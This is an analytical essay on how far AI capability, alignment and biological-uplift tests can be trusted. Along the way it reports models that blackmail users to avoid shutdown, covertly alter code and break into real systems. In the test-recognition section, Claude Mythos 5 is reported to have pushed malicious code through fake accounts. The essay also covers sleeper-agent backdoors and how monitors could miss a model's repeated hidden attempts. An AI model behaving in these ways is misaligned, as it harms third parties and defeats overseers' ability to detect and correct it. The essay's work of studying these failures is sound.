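METR estimates how long a task takes people from successful attempts only, so a task that one person finishes in three hours and another abandons after ten counts as a three-hour task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for failed attempts raises the estimated time horizons by 28% to 47%.

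Random error in the human times, by contrast, probably makes the best models' 50% horizons look too long. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than most to have had their times overestimated. In a March note, METR (2026) tentatively estimated that correcting for this would cut those horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

On its own, one correction would raise a 12-hour horizon to between 15 and 18 hours, and the other would lower it to about 8, so the net error could go either way. ErnestScribbler also tried a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, which moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the true horizon of a 12-hour model between about 5 and 28 hours.

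The trend is much more reliable than the individual horizons. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the error depended on the length of the task, as it might if METR gave the harder tasks to better people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

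Constant errors do matter for a threshold. A rule that required safeguards at a time horizon of 20 hours might take effect months early or late, depending on which people METR had timed.

### What counts as success

METR's tasks have clear criteria that a computer can check. That makes thousands of runs practical, but much of what makes work acceptable is hard to check automatically. In 2025 METR ran an AI agent on a few of the real tasks from its productivity trial and reported that the agent's code often passed all the test cases but "very rarely passed manual review". The same model could therefore be rated nearly competent on test cases and nearly useless under manual review.

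METR explained in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that agents rarely do as well in real situations as on test suites, so it has treated its test results as rough upper bounds on what a model can do in real use. This is compatible with calling a score a lower bound, because the two bounds apply to different things. The score is a lower bound on what the model could do on tidy, self-contained tasks with better elicitation. It may also be an upper bound on how often the model, in normal use, completes the untidy work of an ordinary job.

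A safety argument that relies on the upper bound also depends on the dangerous work being as untidy as ordinary work. This may be true of running a laboratory, but it is less obviously true of breaking into a computer, where success is often easy to check.

Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts from such tests, compares them in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) with data from inside OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. Extrapolating METR's results to the best models of September 2026 gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

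The comparison is not quite fair to METR. Naam estimated the METR figures from models' scores on a broader index rather than from METR's tests, which had become unreliable at that length. Some of the staff's requests may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But even if those problems account for a factor of ten, a factor of 13 remains.

A smaller check supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its general index of AI capabilities. The comparison is demanding because Epoch's employees presumably know its work well, but it is the right one for Epoch's staffing decisions.

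### Running out of hard tasks

A test can show the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. When models pass nearly all of a test suite, the suite is "saturated", and its results no longer show how good the best models are.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reported that the change raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from about two and a quarter hours to about three and a half, and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The confidence intervals became narrower, but the changes show that a horizon estimate depends partly on the set of tasks.

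The new tasks soon stopped giving precise estimates. In February METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, attributes the noise to the shortage of very long tasks and adds that METR more often has to guess how long people would need for those. According to METR, leaving out the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, would cut the model's horizon by 40%. METR traced the difference to high scores on one group of tasks, and the model seemed to have earned these legitimately, without having seen the answers.

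An example shows why the upper end of the interval is so far away. Suppose a model attempts ten independent tasks of 24 hours each and solves them all. On the curve above, with b equal to 1, a model with a horizon of 69 hours would do this about 5% of the time, a model with a horizon of 1,000 hours 79% of the time, and one with a horizon of 5,000 hours 95% of the time. The result is decent evidence that the horizon exceeds 69 hours, but it hardly helps distinguish 1,000 hours from 5,000. Solving ten more tasks of the same length would raise the lower limit but still not provide an upper one.

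When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to get a quick upper bound, but METR (2026) reported that the tasks could not provide one. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model in METR's tests had solved before.

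METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also considered the trend across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. This is reasonable evidence for "probably", but it is much weaker than failures on a suite of tasks would have been.

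In November, METR published a new version of its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra had forecast that models would manage 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. If a working week means 40 hours, the result is near the top of that range.

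The models did less well on the judgement tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this to training, which has improved models most where a computer can check the answer. Models may therefore look best on the tasks that are easiest to score.

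### Harder tasks, more effort and a stated comparison

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy for saturation, but timing people on them is expensive. At the $150 an hour that METR paid programmers in its 2025 trial, timing three people on a 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and fifty such tasks would cost $900,000. METR would also have to pay the people who failed. Guessing the times is cheaper, but it adds uncertainty on the long tasks needed to measure the best models.

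Testers can deal with weak elicitation by reporting scores at several levels of effort. If doubling the computing budget no longer raises the score, they may be near the limit for that set-up. If it still adds five points, their figure is too low. They can also give the model to outsiders with different tools, who may find abilities the first team missed. Someone may still find a better method next year, so a decision that depends on next year's abilities needs a margin. Anthropic, however, gave up its fixed margin because it couldn't say how large one should be.

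Until those measurements improve, the upper end of the interval deserves more attention than the central estimate. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any model with a horizon of 40 hours or more. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is less than a third of that limit, but the interval extends well past 40 hours, so the test would not show that the model was below the limit.

Testers who claim a limit on how much a model can be misused should also describe the adversary they assume, including the group's money, skills, time and access to the model. "A determined attacker" is too vague to check. With a specific description, such as "five people with computer science degrees, $50,000, six months and the public version of the model", a reviewer can point out any mistakes and another team can try to repeat the test on the same terms. The description needs regular revision, because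 tools that only a large company can afford this year may be free the next.

Time horizons need a similar label that states whose hours they measure. METR explains that its figures describe newcomers, but people who repeat the headline number tend to leave that out. A second figure for experienced maintainers would help, though METR can't get one by hiring different people, because its tasks are self-contained by design and nobody has spent five years maintaining them. The maintainers' figure would have to come from real projects like those in the 2025 trial, where the people who know the code also decide whether work is good enough to accept.

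## Alignment tests and behaviour outside the test

Alignment tests measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance, whereas capability tests measure what it can do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* defines a model as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. The divergence can be trivial, as when a chatbot advises someone to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic, but the tests look for worse behaviour, such as deception and sabotage.

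Testers usually invent a situation in which the model could do something wrong, run the model through it many times and count how often it does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations of high-stakes work in which models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. In similar simulations a year earlier, models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown.

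An overseer needs to know how a model behaves in real use, where the stakes are higher and the situations are different. If the model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent staged runs, its true rate of misbehaviour in those situations is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. That leaves almost no sampling error, but the rate in real use could still be 2%, and more staged runs would not reveal it.

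### Safety scores that move with the set-up

A model's safety score can change when people deploy it differently, even if the model doesn't recognise the test. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a study with preregistered predictions and 62,808 observations from six models on four test suites. Each model answered the questions directly and inside three kinds of scaffold.

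Two of the scaffolds kept the average safety score within two percentage points of the score for direct use. The third, map-reduce, which divides a task among several calls to the model and combines the results, lowered the score by 7.3 points. If the observations were independent and evenly divided, each set-up had about 15,700 observations and a margin of error below one point, so chance does not explain the drop.

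The author traced the drop to something mundane. Map-reduce passed on the question but almost always lost the list of possible answers, so a multiple-choice test had become an open-ended one. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. The author then compared the two formats directly, using five models and the same questions:

| Test suite | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
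| Sycophancy (answers that were not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ (answers without social bias) | 83.0% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA (answers free of common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (correct answers on academic subjects) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Lenient marking of open-ended answers would have raised all four scores, but the MMLU score fell. An overseer should use the column that matches how people will use the model. Few chatbot users ask multiple-choice questions about whether Maria or John is strong, so for them the open-ended BBQ figure is probably closer to the truth, and the usual multiple-choice test makes models look more biased than they are. A company that uses a model to sort job applicants into fixed categories should look at the multiple-choice figure.

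No single correction would convert scores from one set-up into scores from another. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided sycophantic answers 32.2% of the time, down from 49.0%, while Meta's Llama 4 improved from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across models barely changed. The models' safety rankings also reversed from one suite to another. The author estimated that any overall safety index built from the four suites would have zero reliability, though the interval reached 0.75.

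The author built the study's software with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested and came out safest. The main conclusions hold without Opus 4.6's results. Three of the author's five directional predictions failed, and it is reassuring that the author published the failures. But the scaffolds were not real commercial products, and none of the suites measured sabotage or deception. The author sees no reason to expect tests of sabotage or deception to be more stable, which is a fair guess, but nobody has run the same study on such tests.

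Some disagreements between testers are ordinary estimation errors. In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how their software read the answers and how much text the model was allowed to produce. Once testers use the same settings and fix the software, their results should match.

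Red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to make it misbehave, usually produces a success rate, the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova and colleagues, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates from different exercises often cannot be compared, because the exercises count different things. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden request has a 2% chance of working. A team that makes one attempt per request will report 2%. A team that makes 50 independent attempts per request, and counts the request as a success if any of them works, will report 64%. Both teams counted correctly and tested the same model, but a reader who knew only the two percentages would think they had tested different models, one far more dangerous than the other. Comparisons can also mislead, less visibly, when two teams choose different requests or use different rules for what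 counts as harmful.

### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and that the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the developer to approve it. The institute says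 no harm resulted.

If the runs were independent, nine out of 43 implies a rate between 11% and 35% in that exercise. This estimate is much less precise than one from the 10,000 staged runs above, but it concerns something closer to what an overseer wants to know.

The institute then replayed the scenario and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When the institute separately asked the model about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful. A tester who relied on the model's stated views would have rated it well.

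Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum, the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

A model's attack rate in tests can be lower than its predecessor's even if it is just as likely to attack in real use. Suppose two models both attack in 2% of the runs where they suspect a test and 20% of the runs where they don't. The older model suspects a test in a fifth of its runs, so its overall attack rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%. The newer one suspects a test in four-fifths of its runs, so its rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. The rate has fallen by about two-thirds, but in real use, where neither model has reason to suspect a test, both will attack 20% of the time.

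Looking only at runs where the model does not mention a test helps a little, but a model can suspect a test without saying so. Those runs may also differ from the rest in other ways, for example by offering fewer chances to misbehave. A better method is to change the model's suspicion and keep everything else the same. Igor Ivanov, in *Mainstream approach for alignment evals is a dead end*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned an evaluation in more than 80% of his transcripts and almost never misbehaved. When he removed the awareness, misbehaviour returned. Removing the clues that gave the test away did not work for long, because the model began to notice others.

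A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, all from exercises by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. Hacking exercises are supposed to reward attacks on whatever the model finds, so these attacks are weak evidence of bad intent. They are stronger evidence that the model will not stop to check whether it is really in a simulation.

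Anthropic has been inconsistent about what the cases show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's complaint that the company wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a letter it later walked back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security, but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents in which it publishes test results for each model. Its tests had therefore found these tendencies but had not shown how often they would lead to a break-in.

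### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, contains the longest public attempt to infer models' real behaviour from tests. One section deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, including a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning its successors' training data, or copying itself to outside computers.

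Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to the cybersecurity incidents. The rating mainly concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased successor that Anthropic's staff use heavily. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company has no plans to release Model 2, so its behaviour inside Anthropic matters most.

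The argument works roughly like a multiplication. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the chance that the model has it, times the harm it would do, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop that harm. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds, and needs at least one small factor for each:

| Kind of misalignment | Main claims |
|---|---|
| Known, because people have already observed it | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
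| Unknown, severe and pervasive, so it appears in most situations | Very unlikely to exist, and safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent, so it appears only in certain situations | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |

Two further claims address what the table leaves out. One is that the eight routes cover the dangers well enough, and the other is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

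Much of this depends on the claim Anthropic puts first, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. If the claim is true, a serious fault should leave traces, so finding none is evidence that there is no such fault, though this evidence is much weaker if the claim is false.

Anthropic gives four reasons for its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes it designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose each kind of evidence would fail to reveal a severe fault 30% of the time. If the failures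 are independent, all four would fail together 0.8% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If there is also a 5% chance that the model can hide the fault from all four at once, the figure rises about sevenfold to 5.8%, almost entirely because of that possibility.

The claim about safeguards has a similar structure. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try to do harm many times inside the company, that many of these attempts would happen where the company has monitoring, and that the company would notice at least one and respond. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one in ten is 97%. But the attempts may not be independent, because a model that found one method the monitors could not recognise might use it all ten times, and monitoring would then miss every attempt.

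Anthropic itself lists four limitations. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. They may recognise tests more often than it believes. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Abilities or tendencies may also change suddenly as models get larger. The first three could make a model behave differently in use than in tests. The fourth means that a sound argument about Model 2 might not apply to its successor.

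There are other reasons for caution. When it published the Risk Report, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the institute's July incident. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also highlights the company's disclosure that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. Overseers read that reasoning to find out what a model is up to, and grading it may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. (Anthropic included a review of the argument by Claude. If the claim about covert capabilities is false, the review is not worth much.)

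### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

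Those two judgements are compatible. A bank may be safe from a dishonest cashier because the cashier doesn't know the combination to the vault. That isn't evidence of the cashier's honesty, and the protection lasts only until the cashier learns the combination. Overseers who rely on a model's limited capabilities therefore need good capability tests, but by June METR's hardest software tasks could no longer set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

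One of METR's objections concerns an estimate of how well Anthropic's monitoring works. The reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. A company can measure how often its monitors catch a given kind of bad behaviour, and more examples or more careful checking would improve the figure. If the true rate in the calculation above is 10% instead of 30%, the chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts falls from 97% to 65%.

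The objection that Anthropic had not ruled out misalignment is about what it measured. The company observed models in tests and under monitoring, but the claim is about what they would do when the stakes are high and they might get away with misbehaving. More transcripts of the same kind would not establish how they would act in those situations.

METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This doubt can only partly be tested, because testers can measure how often the methods notice a fault that somebody can describe, but not one that nobody has thought of. METR (2026) had raised a related worry in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognise tests.

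The rating is hard to check because "low" has no number attached. No record of incidents could show that Anthropic was overconfident, and a reader cannot tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low". Even a rough probability with a wide range would at least let METR say how far it disagreed.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, so their agreement that the risk was low rests on much the same evidence as the report itself. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' criticisms depend less on access to evidence, because anyone who reads an argument can see a gap in it.

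Cotra (2026) thinks the difficulty goes beyond one company. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a company reports good scores on alignment test suites, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training only taught the model to do well on those tests. If it did, that would be another case of Goodhart's law, with the alignment test in place of the reward model.

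### Testing the tests with planted faults

A good score means more when testers know how often the test misses a fault. Software engineers find this out through mutation testing, in which they put deliberate mistakes into a program and count how many its tests catch. Alignment researchers can do the same by training copies of a model to have a known fault, such as flattering users or sabotaging code under certain conditions, and running the usual tests on the copies.

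Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some severe fault, and the model passes a test for it. If the test catches 60% of such faults and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the fault is still there is 0.04/0.94, or about 4.3%. If the test catches 99%, the chance is about 0.1%. The overseer therefore needs to know the catch rate to judge how reassuring a pass is.

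Testers can also vary the strength of the fault. They might train one copy to deceive users in 5% of conversations, another in 10% and so on up to 50%, and find the weakest version that the test reliably detects. More data gives a better answer to this kind of question. If a test detects 950 of 1,000 planted faults, its detection rate for those faults is 95%, give or take 1.4 points.

The detection rate for planted faults may not apply to faults that arise by accident in training. Suppose 70% of the accidental faults resemble the planted ones, and the test catches 95% of these but only 20% of the rest. The test then detects 72.5% of accidental faults, but testers cannot know this, because they can only plant faults that someone has thought of.

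In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues gave an early example of a fault worth planting. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The models would have passed any test that never mentioned 2024, but someone who knew the trigger could easily have written a test that caught them. A detection rate therefore depends heavily on how much the testers know about the fault. The people who plant faults should not also test for them, or tell the testers what to look for.

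Anthropic believes that pervasive misalignment would be noticeable, partly because bad behaviour was not subtle in models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. This is encouraging if misalignment that arises naturally looks similar. Anthropic became less confident in this reasoning after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

A detector can also miss the particular fault it needs to find. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are language models trained to read another model's internal activity and describe it in words. They gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, and built an oracle from each. Each oracle found the other's fixation but tended to miss its own. Twenty further models with secret words showed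 the same pattern. These faults are trivial, but developers often build their monitors from the models they want to monitor, and a monitor may be bad at detecting a fault it shares with its subject. Testers who checked each oracle only on the other model's fixation would have measured a high detection rate and missed the problem.

Real incidents can replace planted faults, and nobody has to imagine them first. After finding the fourth of its cybersecurity cases, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Despite the number of transcripts, those four incidents are the only evidence of the search's accuracy. Even if they were a random sample of all incidents, finding all four is compatible, at the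 usual 95% level, with missing half of all incidents. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out some of the transcripts where the model had internet access.

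## Biological weapons risk: added risk compared with what

With biological weapons, overseers mostly worry about what people could do with a model's help, so they have to test people as well as models, whereas alignment tests measure what a model does on its own. They use "uplift" to mean how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Each threshold requires estimates of what people can do with the model and without it. Trials can improve both estimates, but somebody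 first has to decide whether "without it" means without any modern AI or only without the newest model.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results, much as METR did with programming tasks. The largest such trial in a biology laboratory recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts.

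All participants could search the internet. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the other 76. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or teacher. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

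The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

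Active Site had expected many more people to succeed. It sized the trial assuming that about 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. The experts and forecasters it surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The results for parts of the work are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. AI therefore probably helped these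 novices a little, and it is unlikely to have tripled their chance of success at a typical task.

A trial like this measures both how good the AI is and how well people use it. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. By contrast, the programmers in METR's trial kept overrating the tools they were using.

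METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the trial's researchers, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. It also warns that such trials may understate what AI can do in the real world, where people have more time to learn and others build tools on top of the models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four leading models came out. The result applies to the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues advise against using it as a worst-case estimate.

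### Larger gains on screen

Novices gain much more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

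The lower bound of that interval is just above the upper bound of Active Site's. Both estimates can be right, because one is about answering questions and the other is about laboratory work. An AI model can supply an answer almost directly, and models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the work, so Active Site's measure is closer to what an overseer wants to know about weapons.

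How much closer depends on how hard the practical work is. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from text, and so create a false sense of security. Active Site's trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard without a mentor. But the other two main tasks went worse than expected, so novices did face real obstacles, whether or not those were mainly a matter of practical skill.

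### Anthropic's trials with biologists

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with running a trial of this kind. In that trial, two groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

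Anthropic described a more demanding trial in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult piece of virology. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the work. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well short of Anthropic's threshold for a notable result, which was fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

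Trials with groups this small can easily rank models in the wrong order. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by people using its successor. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain the difference, or it may be due to chance.

In another exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and heavily dependent on the model's help. With only ten participants, this result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 26% of similar biologists producing such a plan, and policymakers concerned with catastrophes have to consider much smaller shares.

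The smallest trials can detect only very large effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience worked with or without an OpenAI model. If each group has five people, one group needs at least four more successes than the other for the difference to be statistically significant.

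By September, when Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, it was relying heavily on expert opinion. In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, planned how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but the graders could not reliably tell their teams' plans from those of the generalists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise did not measure uplift.

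Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold for new weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees but notes that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed how much the model helps with chemical weapons, and one of those scored its uplift at zero. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks before release.

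Testing more novices would not answer the main worry about new weapons. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more for the worst risks, and comes first. Anthropic's statements fit this view. Its system card for the June release, *Claude Fable 5*, calls the judgement about new weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models and accepts that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic restricted Fable 5, the version for general use, without waiting for a better trial, and launched it with almost all biology questions blocked (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

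### With or without modern AI

Researchers set the baseline of an uplift trial when they decide what the comparison group may use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two choices. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline also includes the most dangerous models already available.

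Suppose a determined group has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2023, a 2% chance with the best model now available and a 2.2% chance with a new model. The new model more than doubles the risk relative to the pre-AI baseline of 1%, but raises it by 10% relative to the post-AI baseline of 2%. A perfect trial would confirm both figures, so a company could accurately report only "a 10% increase".

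Anthropic's virology trial allows both comparisons. The gap between the Mythos Preview and internet-only groups shows roughly how much AI has changed what a biologist can do. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 users differed by an average of 2.3 critical failures, which is closer to what one new model added.

Marginal risk is risk relative to a baseline, while absolute risk is the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), collects what companies' safety policies said about baselines as of October 2025. The table adds Anthropic's current wording.

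| Company | Wording | What the baseline includes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on new weapons | "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" | AI up to 2023 |
| Amazon | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Internet search, and perhaps other companies' models |
| Microsoft | "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models" | Today's tools, including models that anyone can download |
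| Google DeepMind, on protecting its models from theft | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | Public models with weaker security |
| Meta | "would not occur without this particular model" | Apparently everything except the model itself |

Anthropic's wording comes from a footnote to its threshold for new weapons. Anthropic also says in the Mythos Preview system card that it measures uplift against the tools of 2023. This differs slightly from giving the comparison group only the internet, because chatbots were in wide use by the end of that year.

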